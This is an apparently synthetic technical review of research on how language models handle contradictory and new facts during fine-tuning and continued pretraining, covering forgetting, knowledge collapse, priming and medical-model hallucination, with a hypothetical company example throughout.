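Pham and colleagues found that uncertainty rises in the last layers of models with two stored answers, but this doesn't show that those layers affect which answer the model gives. To test whether they do, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal computation with the same part from another run. They took the replacement from a copy trained on only one version of each biography, and counted how often the model with two stored answers switched to that version.

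They also intervened on attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. For each case, they found the 30 heads that contributed most to the desired answer and reran the model with those heads' outputs multiplied by five. They repeated both interventions on facts from DynamicQA, a dataset of real-world conflicts, after training the models on original and altered passages.

| Model | Best single layer: invented people | Best single layer: real-world facts | Strengthened heads: invented people | Strengthened heads: real-world facts |
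|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 57.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 99.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 83.9% | 48.3% |

The best layer to replace was always among the last few. Strengthening particular attention heads worked far better than replacing a whole layer, so the model must still have held the losing answer in a usable form. Real-world conflicts were harder to reverse, perhaps because the original corpus already mentioned the same names in many other contexts. In those conflicts, fewer heads supported only one of the two answers.

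The team found no common set of heads that resolved every conflict. They suggest that separate parts of the model retrieve each answer, and that the model gives the one with the stronger signal. If so, rewording a question could change the answer by strengthening one signal, without changing the stored facts. That would fit the effect of dates and the results on the Vietnamese administrative reform, where most models gave only the old answer until the question mentioned the reform. The biography experiment didn't compare different wordings systematically, so it supports this account only indirectly.

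Other experiments also point to the later layers. Hossain and colleagues reversed 72–85% of conflicts in the models they studied by replacing the activations from an undated question with those from a dated one at the most effective layer. Churina and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on false text, and its preference for false answers appeared mainly from layer 25 of 36 onwards.

These results don't show that the facts are stored in the last layers, because by then the activations at the end of the question already contain most of the model's prediction, so copying them partly copies the answer. The shift that Hossain and colleagues calculated at a late layer also worked at least as well when they applied it near the start of the network, where patching had almost no effect. These methods show where a choice between answers becomes visible and how to change it, but not which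 weights a trainer should protect.

### Contradictory examples that the model does not learn

New data can also fail to change the answer. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, retested fine-tuned models on the same examples they had trained on. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question, asked it five times, and counted the example as unlearned if the model never chose the right option. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of examples remained unlearned, even though the training loss had levelled off.

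The researchers attribute these failures to five causes: missing background knowledge, conflict with what the base model has stored, contradictions within the fine-tuning data, forgetting of earlier examples, and too little training on rare or complex patterns. The 15.3% includes failures from all five causes, so it does not measure how often updates fail. They identified conflicts by looking for questions on which the base model was confident in an answer that differed from the one in the fine-tuning data.

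Their test is well suited to finding such answers. With four options, a model that guessed at random would be right at least once in five attempts about 76% of the time, so most guesses would not be labeled "unlearned". An answer that is wrong every time is more likely to reflect a stable preference, although a misleading option could also produce it.

As a remedy, Xue and colleagues continued pretraining the base model on reliable documents about the disputed points before fine-tuning it. Accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 1.6 to 2.8 points. This is weak evidence that conflict caused the failures, because the documents would also have supplied missing background. The benchmark scores also don't measure how many of the previously unlearned examples the model then learned.

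These examples, in which the old answer survived, are consistent with the well-known facts that changed under repeated false text, because a fine-tuning set may contain a fact only once, whereas the false-text experiment presented each one in hundreds of passages. Training on a single question that names Daly could leave "Novak" in place, while training on many articles might replace it. Nobody has measured how the number of repetitions needed depends on how firmly the model has stored the old answer. A trainer can at least test the model on the archive's claims after training, since a low training loss doesn't guarantee that the model learned every one.

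### Whether the last answer wins

In continued pretraining, the model trains on the closed corpus first and the archive second. This order could favour the archive, because its text pushes the weights towards Daly and the old documents are no longer there to push them back towards Novak. The associative-memory account of forgetting predicts the same result, but also that a large initial margin in favour of Novak would take more training to overcome.

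None of these experiments tests the prediction directly. The conflicting biographies were mixed together, as were the true and false mathematical solutions. The well-known facts came first in pretraining, but no run taught the false answers before the true ones. The handover study examined finished models, whose developers had not published the order of their training text.

The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning on several datasets in sequence. Xue and colleagues reversed the order of the datasets and found that models tended to lose what they had learned from the earlier ones. Shuffling all the examples together, and repeating those from datasets on which accuracy had dropped, raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.5 points. But the datasets did not contain conflicting versions of the same facts, so these results show that models retain recent training better in general, not that the newer of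 two contradictory answers survives.

A direct test would train three copies of one base model on equal numbers of passages naming Novak and Daly. One copy would get the Novak passages first, one would get the Daly passages first, and one would get them shuffled. Using invented companies would remove any advantage that either name had from pretraining, and repeating the test with real companies would show how much that advantage matters.

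## How contradictory facts damage other knowledge

A trainer who adds Daly's appointment to the training data wants to change one answer, the name of Brennick's chief executive. The training may also change answers that the new data doesn't contradict, such as the city of the head office or the capital of Hungary. Clemente and colleagues tracked such facts and concluded that training on contradictory facts destroys the model's knowledge of them, whereas training on new facts leaves most of it intact. They measured a large difference, but their two conditions differed in more than whether the added facts were contradictory.

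### Retention after new and contradictory facts

Clemente and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 small. They trained it on 2,000 short factual statements, the old facts, and then on 1,000 new ones. To test contradiction, they then trained it on 1,000 statements that contradicted the new ones. Nothing contradicted the old facts, so any loss among them was a side effect. The team ran each test five times with different facts.

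They also tested whether it matters which weights change. During the earlier training, they summed each neuron's gradients to record how much it had contributed to learning. In some runs they then updated only rarely used neurons, or only heavily used ones, and froze the rest. In other runs they updated the neurons with the largest gradients on the incoming facts, the same selection without the heavily used neurons, or a random selection.

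Learning new facts did little harm to old knowledge. After full training on the new facts, the model still recalled about 93% of the old ones correctly. When only rarely used neurons were updated, it recalled more than 98%, although it then needed more neurons to learn the new facts. Updating random neurons gave similar results, and updating heavily used ones made the model forget slightly more old facts.

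Contradictory facts did far more harm. Each table cell gives the share of old facts the model still answered correctly, then the share of contradictory facts it learned. ROME and MEMIT edit a model by calculating a change to its feed-forward weights for each chosen fact, instead of training it on text.

| What changed | 10 contradictory facts | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 10.7% / 100% | 23.8% / 99.8% | 18.2% / 99.1% |
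| 8,000 rarely used neurons | 90.9% / 2.0% | 43.3% / 5.9% | 21.8% / 28.3% |
| 8,000 heavily used neurons | 62.2% / 97.2% | 53.0% / 93.6% | 20.0% / 99.5% |
| 8,000 neurons with the largest gradients | 59.6% / 98.8% | 54.2% / 96.9% | 19.9% / 99.6% |
| The same, without heavily used neurons | 63.8% / 96.4% | 53.1% / 76.0% | 24.0% / 99.3% |
| 8,000 random neurons | 82.7% / 38.0% | 50.8% / 19.3% | 19.4% / 66.3% |
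| ROME | 89.1% / 24.0% | 43.1% / 30.0% | 15.2% / 16.0% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% / 0% | 97.6% / 0.4% | 60.5% / 19.8% |

No method that learned most of the 1,000 contradictory facts kept even a quarter of the old ones. Updating rarely used neurons had protected old facts from new ones, but it did not protect them from contradictory ones. When the team updated 20,000 of these neurons, the model learned 99.6% of the contradictory facts and kept only 7.7% of the old ones. With 8,000 rarely used neurons and 100 contradictory facts, the model learned only about 6% of the contradictory facts but still forgot more than half of the old ones.

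Clemente and colleagues found the same pattern in two larger models, GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, whose results they present as graphs. GPT-2 XL kept nearly all the tracked facts after learning new ones but lost many after training on contradictory ones, even in runs where it failed to learn the contradictions. The team also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. LoRA models learned fewer of the contradictory facts than of the new ones, but their old knowledge still collapsed. It is less certain that new facts are harmless in the larger models, because the 2,000 tracked facts are a tiny share of the models' knowledge and training could have damaged the rest.

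### Other differences between the two conditions

The contradictory facts came one training stage after the new ones, when scores on the old facts had already fallen by about 7 points. A second round of new facts would probably have lowered those scores further, though hardly by another 75 points.

Under full training, the model also needed about twice as many passes through the data to learn contradictory facts, so its weights probably moved further. Extra passes can't be the whole explanation, because the LoRA runs used the same settings for both kinds of fact and still showed the collapse. But the same number of passes may still change the weights by different amounts, since a model that is confident in a different answer starts with larger errors.

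*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) raises this problem about its own experiments, which also used invented facts that conflicted with those the model had stored. It cites a finding that a model forgets more the further training moves it. It also reports that 24 training steps on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples.

In the table, ten contradictory facts did more damage than 1,000 when all the weights could change. If the number of contradictions determined the harm, ten should have done the least. Training repeatedly on the same ten sentences might damage a small model whatever they state, which could explain the result. Clemente and colleagues ran the smaller tests only with contradictory facts, so the effect of ten new facts is unknown. A fairer comparison would replace the third stage with another 1,000 new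 facts and match the runs by how far the weights had moved.

The experiment is also very different from training on a company archive. The contradictions were short false statements, like those in the team's classifier test, and here they also reversed facts that the researchers had just drilled into the model.

### Collapse without contradiction, and contradiction without collapse

A model can forget many old facts even when the new ones don't contradict them. Kaplan and colleagues measured a loss of about 15 points from new facts alone. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* reports a more severe case in OLMo 2 1B. The researchers selected facts from CounterFact that the model knew, then fine-tuned it on new facts that contradicted none of them. Its recall of the old facts collapsed while it could still answer almost no questions about the new ones.

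When the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, recall of the old facts recovered as the model learned the new ones, then slowly declined, but when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. The proposed explanation is that a product's type helps predict its maker, so the general shift in the model's representations that blocks recall of the old facts keeps helping with the new ones, and training never reverses it. Many new facts in Brennick's archive would probably be predictable in this way.

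Most of the old facts were still in the weights. For each weight matrix, the researchers subtracted the largest component (the top singular direction) of the change that training had made. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, whereas subtracting a random component of the same size restored none. Clemente and colleagues did not test whether their model's lost facts could be recovered this way, so some of the facts they describe as destroyed may have still been in the weights but inaccessible to the model.

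Some contradictions do almost no harm. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) trained a small two-layer model on facts about 2,048 artificial entities arranged in rings. Each fact stated which entity lies a given number of places from another. They then used ROME to replace correct answers with wrong ones at different distances around the ring.

| Edit | Recall lost (points) |
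|---|---|
| Wrong answer one place from the correct one | about 2 |
| Two places away | about 67 |
| Three or four places away | 75–77 |
| Correcting an answer the model had got wrong | about 22 |

Nishi and colleagues' explanation is that the model had also arranged its representations of the entities in a ring, and moving one answer a long way distorted the arrangement that all the other facts depended on. They found a similar trend in Llama 3 8B when they used MEMIT to shift the model's answers to questions about the order of the months by one, two or three months. Larger shifts caused more distortion in the model's ring of months and a bigger drop in its score on a general reasoning test.

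These experiments edited weights directly, so the percentages don't apply to continued pretraining. They do show that some contradictions are much larger changes than others. When a model is trained on an archive, a corrected date may do less damage than a change in a company's location from one continent to another, although nobody has tested this with ordinary documents.

### What interference would predict

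The interference theory of forgetting may explain why contradictory facts did more damage than new ones, but Clemente and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A contradictory fact has the same subject as the stored fact it contradicts. The model represents that subject much like others it knows, so changing its answer about that subject may affect its answers about the others more than training on an unfamiliar name would. Training also has to undo the stored answer before the model gives a different one.

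Learning a fact that contradicts a stored one can damage other knowledge more than learning a new fact, because it requires a larger change in the model's scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has stored French as an actress's mother tongue and scores French 4 above English. New text gives her mother tongue as English, and training continues until English leads by 4, a change of 8. For an actress about whom the model has stored nothing, the two languages start level, so the same lead requires a change of only 4. If the representation of another French speaker overlaps by 0.3 with that of either actress, the scores for that speaker shift towards English by 30% of the change, which is 2.4 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. If French led by 2 for this speaker, only the contradictory fact would reverse the model's answer.

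This would also explain how a model can lose old facts without learning the contradictory ones. Training starts lowering the score for French at the first step, long before English overtakes it. The harm should be greatest where many subjects share the disputed answer, as with languages and countries. Few other facts in a model have "Petra Novak" as their answer, so replacing her name might do less damage than these experiments suggest. On this account, contradictory and new facts do damage by the same mechanism, but contradictory facts require a larger change to the model.

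### Errors in connected facts

*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines which undisputed facts much newer models get wrong after an update. The researchers built FACTPROP, a network of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities, and checked every fact against Wikidata. Two facts are linked if they share an entity, and the distance between any two facts is the number of links between them.

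In each run, the researchers taught a model one false fact, such as that the capital of France is Lyon, through 150 question-and-answer pairs. They mixed in 500 other pairs to protect the rest of the model's knowledge, and trained with LoRA. They then tested up to 30 other facts at each distance from one to five, using the same questions before and after training:

flip rate = facts answered correctly before but wrongly after ÷ facts answered correctly before.

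Across nearly 139,000 tests, the flip rate was 36%, ranging from 21% for Gemma 4 31B to 52% for Qwen3.5 9B. The other two models, Qwen3.6 27B and Qwen3.5 2B, had rates of 34% and 38%. So the collapse is not limited to GPT-2. However, the study had no condition in which models learned new facts, so it can't show whether contradiction made the collapse worse.

Errors appeared at every distance Zhang and colleagues tested. In runs with 30 false facts, Qwen3.5 9B lost 94% of the facts at distance one, 80% at distance two and 75% at distance five. This small decline makes it doubtful that the errors spread along the connections between facts, because facts five links apart usually have little to do with each other. General damage to the model would produce much the same pattern. The researchers asked 50 unrelated questions to rule this out, but they don't report the scores in the paper.

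The team measured a fact's popularity by counting how many facts in the network point to its answer. "United States" had the highest count. Facts with popular answers flipped more often than others in all four models. Similar names did not explain the flips, because pairs of entities with nearly identical names made up less than 1% of the pairs, although their flip rate was 64%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that popular facts share representations or retrieval routes with many other facts, so changing one disturbs more of the model's knowledge than changing a rare one. To look for evidence, they measured how much an update changed the model's attention to the entity named in a neighbouring question. In Qwen3.5 9B, the average change was 0.42 after an update to a popular fact and 0.19 after an update to a rare one. Two other models showed smaller differences in the same direction, but the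 pattern was inconsistent beyond immediate neighbours.

There is better evidence that popular facts are easily damaged than that changing them spreads more errors. The second effect was clear only in Qwen3.5 9B. Even in that model, the order reversed in the runs with 30 false facts, where updates to rare facts flipped 85.1% of the tested facts and updates to popular facts flipped 80.5%, with ten updates in each group. Some of the apparent effect of popularity may also come from the type of question, since an answer like "United States" comes up mainly in questions about countries.

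As a remedy, the team penalised changes in the model's output probabilities on 100 questions with popular answers. This reduced the average flip rate in the same runs from 79.8% to 68.0%, so most of the tested facts still flipped. The same penalty reduced the rate to 74.7% when applied to random questions and to 71.6% when applied to questions with rare answers.

A further test used 100 false facts from each of two existing benchmarks, CounterFact and MQuAKE. Without the penalty, Gemma 4 31B lost 76.5% of the facts unrelated to the updates after training on the CounterFact batch, but 9.3% after training on the MQuAKE batch. Both batches contradicted stored facts and the training method was the same, so differences between the benchmarks' facts or questions must have mattered a great deal. No single figure for the damage per contradiction would therefore be reliable.

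### Fabricated facts in unrelated answers

Training on a false fact can also make a model use a word from that fact where it doesn't belong. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, inserted five absurd paragraphs, one at a time, into the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter PaLM model. In one, mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago. After training on it, the model used "79" when describing mammals' running speed, the distance they travel and their DNA.

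For comparison, the researchers wrote ordinary paragraphs containing the same unusual words, and jumbled versions of the absurd ones. Both spread much less into other answers, and the model forgot them sooner. It retained some of the key words of an absurd paragraph 10,000 training steps after the paragraph last appeared in training, even if it had appeared only ten times.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with 1,320 texts in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. The texts range from true statements to random words, and each contains one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. In one text, people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on this text, a model wrote that polluted water is often muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion".

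The team calls this priming, and measures it with a set of unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is":

priming score = average over the prompts of (keyword's probability after training ÷ its probability before).

The score is a ratio, so it can be high for a word that remains rare. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, the score is 100, but the model would still choose the word only once in a thousand samples. The researchers did confirm that higher probabilities led the model to write the keyword more often.

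The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in its text before training. Priming usually followed when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little when it was higher. The relationship held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and appeared after only three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart. Priming across themes, such as from colours to jobs, was much weaker. The mechanism remains unknown. In PaLM 2, priming increased along with memorisation of the text, but in Gemma and Llama it did not.

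A fact can be improbable to a model without contradicting what it has learned. The base model may give the name of an unknown plant manager as low a probability as it gives "Daly" in an article about Brennick's chief executive, so new facts could spread in the same way as contradictory ones do. If the model's weights are open, a trainer can calculate these probabilities before training and pick out the names, places and numbers that fall below the threshold.

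Sun and colleagues propose two remedies that keep the new information. One is to rewrite the text so that intermediate ideas lead up to the surprising word and make it less improbable. For instance, an article could first explain that Novak had stepped down and that the board had chosen a successor called Daly. On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this rewriting reduced the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama.

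The other remedy is to discard the largest 8% of the weight changes and keep the rest. In PaLM 2, this cut priming by a median of 96%, while the model retained most of what it had learned and predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Results were similar in Gemma and Llama.

In the earlier work, Sun and colleagues had recommended nearly the opposite, keeping only the largest 15% of the changes accumulated over every 500 steps. This removed the false paragraph almost completely and largely preserved what the model had learned from the other training data. The results probably differ because the false paragraph appeared only once in every 25 to 800 batches, so it changed the weights little compared with the main data. In the later tests, the surprising text usually appeared in 20 to 40 consecutive batches. The earlier method is therefore suited to removing a rare falsehood, but it could also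 erase a correct update that appears just as rarely, such as a single press release naming Daly.

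## What continued pretraining of real models has shown

Most experiments on new and contradictory facts used short statements or question lists that researchers wrote for the purpose. Two studies from 2026 used ordinary documents and reached opposite conclusions. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi trained models on updated Wikipedia pages. The models learned some facts but often forgot them, and they got worse at unrelated tasks. Öncel and colleagues trained models on newer web pages, and most of the models improved on questions about both recent and older events.

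### Updated Wikipedia pages

Mousavi and colleagues wanted new text that differed from the original corpus in facts but hardly in style. They chose 50 people and 50 places from the Wikipedia portion of Dolma, collected the pages that mention them most often, and replaced each page with its January 2025 version. This gave 9,171 pages. They then used LoRA to train the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B on these pages for ten passes. OLMo had already trained on earlier versions of the pages. Meta hasn't published the Llama models' training corpus, but it almost certainly includes Wikipedia.

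After each pass, the team asked ten questions about each person or place. Recall here means the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer, so "Daly" would score 50% against "Colm Daly". The team measured unrelated skills with two multiple-choice tests, one using MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and the other using 100 SocialIQA questions about everyday social situations.

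| Model | Recall before training | After 2 passes | After 10 passes | Unrelated skills before | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 41% | 45% | 35% | 64% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 52% | 51% | 72% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30% | 35% | 40% | 50% | 26% |

Perplexity fell steadily in all three models, so it could not be used to detect the drops in recall. Between the second and tenth passes, OLMo's perplexity on the new pages improved from 8.28 to 7.65, while its recall fell below its starting level. Choosing the version with the lowest perplexity would have meant keeping the worst recall in the table.

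Only OLMo's recall clearly rose and then collapsed within ten passes. The larger Llama model's recall barely changed, while the smaller Llama model's recall rose and stayed up. When the team trained the smaller model for 100 passes on just the main pages of the 100 people and places, its recall peaked at 37–38% after three to five passes, then collapsed to 20–23%.

The team wrote its questions from the updated pages, but many of the answers were probably the same in the older versions, since OLMo scored 41% before any further training. The results don't separate changed facts from unchanged ones, so a drop in recall could mean that the model lost old knowledge, failed to keep new facts, or both.

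Mousavi and colleagues conclude that models learn updates mainly about people and places that appeared often in pretraining. They count a person or place as learned once average recall on its ten questions reaches 60%, and the frequent ones start much closer to that threshold. In the smaller Llama model, average recall rose by almost the same amount for frequent names (from 38% to 48%) as for less frequent ones (from 22% to 31%). Even the less frequent group includes Rafael Nadal and Michelle Obama, and all its names appear in at least 1,000 Wikipedia documents. A pump maker like Brennick would be far rarer, and the experiment didn't test names that rare.

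Scores on unrelated skills may have dropped partly because the models stopped following the answer format. The models were prompted to answer with a single letter, and the scoring program took the first valid letter in the output. After ten passes over plain prose, a model could start writing sentences again and be marked wrong on questions it could still answer. After one version of the training, which added tags around names, the smaller Llama model fell to 21% on SocialIQA, where guessing would score 33%. A score that far below chance suggests the model often wasn't choosing between the options.

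The team also traced which internal connections contributed most when the smaller Llama model named the heads of state of 16 countries. Most of the original connections dropped out of this set during the first pass. Mousavi and colleagues see this turnover as an explanation for the forgetting, but the model's average recall was rising at the time, so turnover alone doesn't mean that facts are being lost.

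### Newer web pages

Öncel and colleagues continued pretraining six base models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages filtered from Common Crawl. They used only crawls made after each model's knowledge cutoff, and their main runs made one pass through about 6 billion tokens. They tested the models on Daily Oracle, a set of true/false and four-option questions generated from news articles, and divided the questions into those from before and after each model's cutoff. The score is macro-F1, which measures accuracy for each possible answer separately and averages the results, so a model gains little by always answering "true".

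| Model | Original training tokens per parameter | Change on later events | Change on earlier events |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | about 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3-1B | about 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| OLMo2-1B | about 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Scores rose by an average of 0.043 on later events and 0.027 on earlier ones, and the team counts five of the six models as improved on each, though Llama-3.1-8B's gain on earlier events is too small to show in the rounded scores. Across 13 general benchmarks, every model's average stayed within 0.01 of its starting score. The main exception among individual tests was CommonsenseQA, on which OLMo2-7B fell from 64% to 58%.

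The gains are small and may be exaggerated, because the researchers tried several learning rates for each model and reported the best result. When they repeated the training for two models, scores changed by up to 0.015.

Some of the improvement can't come from learning the events in the questions. The team also wrote questions from pages published after the last training crawl, so the training data could not have described the events in them. Five of the six models improved on these too, and the average gain across all six was 0.028. The models may have gained more recent background knowledge or become better at answering this type of question. Gemma-3-1B's results are consistent with the second explanation. On true/false questions about later events, its macro-F1 rose by 0.11 but its accuracy by only about 0.04, so a large part of the macro-F1 gain came from dividing its answers more evenly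 between true and false.

The researchers also wrote questions from articles in the training data. The models improved about as much on these as on the ordinary Daily Oracle questions, only about 1% of which came from articles in the training data. Training on the source article apparently added little. For Brennick, this suggests a model might not learn Daly's name from one press release in a very large collection.

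In a separate test, Öncel and colleagues updated Llama-3.2-3B three times, each time on six months of newer pages. Its score on events before the cutoff was 0.536 at the start and 0.535 at the end, and its scores on later events were close to those from training on all the pages at once. Repeated updating did not make the losses accumulate, at least over three rounds.

### Answers gained and lost

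An average can stay the same even when many answers change. Öncel and colleagues also compared each model's answers before and after training, question by question. Each cell below gives the percentage of answers that changed from wrong to right, then the percentage that changed from right to wrong.

| Model | Earlier events, true/false | Earlier events, four options | Later events, true/false | Later events, four options |
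|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 26.0 / 9.3 | 7.8 / 5.7 | 25.3 / 13.1 | 11.8 / 6.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.7 / 13.1 | 2.9 / 4.0 | 20.6 / 15.6 | 6.2 / 1.5 |
| OLMo2-1B | 20.0 / 12.3 | 15.1 / 11.7 | 21.5 / 16.7 | 11.3 / 8.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 / 10.4 | 8.2 / 10.8 | 18.1 / 13.2 | 8.8 / 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 / 8.5 | 4.8 / 3.7 | 16.0 / 14.2 | 5.2 / 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 / 10.2 | 1.7 / 1.6 | 10.7 / 11.8 | 2.3 / 1.1 |

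On 13,442 true/false questions about earlier events, Llama-3.1-8B gained about 1,100 correct answers and lost about 1,140 after continued pretraining, so its accuracy changed by only 0.3 points. The gains don't help a customer who needs one of the lost answers, such as the location of their company's head office.

Some rows conflict with results elsewhere in the paper. The figures for OLMo2-7B imply that its accuracy on earlier true/false questions rose by 16.7 points, but the accuracies listed separately show a rise of 7 points, from 62% to 69%. The Llama-3.1-8B figures match its listed accuracies.

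Models that gained more correct answers also tended to lose more of the correct answers they had before. Across 191 comparisons covering different models and training settings, each additional correct answer gained came with about 0.6 additional losses. Guessing could produce part of this pattern, because a model that changes its guesses will gain some correct answers and lose others.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, propose a correction for guessing. They assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random from k options. For every k − 1 wrong guesses, there should then be one lucky right one. Their estimate of the losses due to chance is

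chance losses = (1 − accuracy before) ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after).

For Llama-3.1-8B's true/false answers about earlier events, this gives 0.26 × 0.263, or about 6.8%. Subtracting it lowers the loss from 8.5% to 1.7% and the gain from 8.2% to 1.4%.

The correction is only a rough guide, because it also assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. It predicts that Llama-3.2-1B would lose 17% of the answers by chance alone, but the model lost only 10.2%, so it evidently repeated many of its guesses. Chance probably accounts for some of the 8.5%, but we can't tell how much from these results.

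### Nearly 30 pairs of models

Harmon and colleagues used this measure to compare nearly 30 trained models with the versions they started from, on 12 public benchmarks with about 100 subdivisions. They call forgetting low if the corrected loss is under 10% of questions, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that.

Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, the examples of continued pretraining in a specialist field, showed low to moderate forgetting across most kinds of knowledge. The mathematics models forgot more, and bigger models forgot less. Instruction tuning also caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge.

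This is less forgetting than many earlier experiments found, but an outside trainer may not get the same result. The Qwen team made both the base models and the specialised versions, so it could mix its own pretraining data with the new text. Someone adapting a Qwen model to the Brennick archive doesn't have that data.

The survey also counts some answers as forgotten when the model has only stopped following the format. When asked who was president of the United States, a code model might answer and then continue with code, sometimes placing the answer inside the code. Solved examples in the prompt reduced the problem. In a 2025 preprint of the survey, Harmon and colleagues describe models trained on code reasoning that replied with an option's numerical value instead of its letter. A user might see either behaviour as a fault, but in neither case has the model stated something false about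 the world.

### Why the two studies disagree

The Wikipedia and web-page experiments differ in many ways, and nobody has tested those differences separately. The most important difference may be how much of the model's previous knowledge the new text covers.

Öncel and colleagues attribute the improvement on earlier events mainly to repeated pages. Most of the web addresses in their crawls were not new, so much of the text probably resembled the models' earlier training data and acted as replay. But the Wikipedia pages were also revisions of pages OLMo had trained on, and OLMo still lost recall, so repeated text alone is not enough to preserve it. The web crawls covered a wide range of subjects, whereas the Wikipedia pages centred on 100 people and places and covered little else. Neither team varied the share of repeated pages, so the replay explanation remains untested.

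The amount of text also differed. Even if the Wikipedia pages averaged 10,000 tokens each, they would total only about 92 million tokens, compared with 6 billion in the web experiment. Mousavi and colleagues trained on the Wikipedia pages ten times. But repetition doesn't always cause a collapse. When Öncel and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B on their 6 billion tokens for seven passes, its scores were about the same as after one. The harm may come from repeating a small, narrow collection many times.

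Öncel and colleagues started from base models, which had no instruction-following ability to lose. Mousavi and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models on plain documents. The pages they used for OLMo matched its pretraining corpus but not the instructions and answers it had trained on most recently. Harmon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and Lee in which continued pretraining of instruction-tuned models damaged their abilities and changed how they wrote. Öncel and colleagues also continued pretraining two base models before instruction-tuning them, and most of the gains on recent events survived.

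The two teams also trained different weights: the main web-page runs changed all of them, while the Wikipedia runs used LoRA to change only two sets of matrices in the attention layers. In the Kaplan experiment, the model learned almost no new facts when only the attention layers could change. That restriction could help explain why models learned so little in the Wikipedia runs, but not why their other skills suffered. LoRA itself is not necessarily the problem, since it matched full training in the web-page experiment when it had enough trainable weights. In that experiment, it also covered the feed-forward layers.

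Mousavi and colleagues used the learning rates that gave the lowest perplexity, even though their main finding is that perplexity is a poor guide to factual recall. Öncel and colleagues reported the rates that performed best in their tests. This difference alone would make the web-page results look better.

The questions also differed in difficulty. Models had to write short answers to the Wikipedia questions, but chose from two or four options in the news test. Training can make the right answer slightly more likely without making it likely enough for a model to write it when no options are given. The Wikipedia questions were answerable, since models usually did at least as well with the relevant pages in the prompt as after the best training run.

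The two studies also found similar patterns but emphasised different results. Mousavi and colleagues put less emphasis on the gains in recall that all three of their models showed at their best checkpoints, while Öncel and colleagues put less emphasis on the answers that every model lost. A trainer can expect both gains and losses, and the balance depends on choices that these experiments didn't isolate.

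### Medical models and their bases

Comparisons of finished models seem to support the idea that specialised training increases hallucination. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested seven general models and four medical ones. The median share of answers without hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical models.

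The two groups differ in much more than their medical training. The general models include recent commercial systems such as Google's Gemini, which are probably far larger than medical models like Meditron and Med-Alpaca. Kim and colleagues observe that recent models do well from the start, while older ones, including the medical models, often do badly.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) compares models of similar size, and names the base of each medical model:

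| Model | Base model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | First Llama, 7B | 57.3% |
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2, 7B | 55.7% |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B | 44.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general) | Llama 3.1, 8B | 20.8% |

The rates fall in order of the base models' release dates, from early 2023 to mid-2024, so the models' age could explain the whole pattern. Instruction tuning could also explain it, because the general model's tuning was newer and more extensive.

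Hallucination rates also depend on the questions. On MedMCQA, the four-option medical exam, PMC-LLaMA and Meditron had rates of about 71%. If a wrong option counts as a hallucination, as these figures suggest, random guessing would give a rate of 75%. On one set of questions about research papers, all four models were below 8%. An overall average therefore depends heavily on how many questions come from each test.

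Testing Meditron against Llama 2 and BioMistral against Mistral 7B, with the same questions and format, would keep model age and size the same within each pair. Without that comparison, the figures show that a buyer shouldn't assume a medical model is more reliable, but they don't show that medical training made it less reliable.

### When developers blame the data

Papers often offer explanations based on mismatch without testing them. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) repeats the 76.6% and 51.3% figures and attributes the gap to fine-tuning on narrow clinical text. In its account, such text gives models strong expectations about the field, while broader data leaves them better able to recognise uncertainty. It also reports no statistically significant difference in ordinary accuracy between the medical models (88.7%) and the general ones (85.2%).

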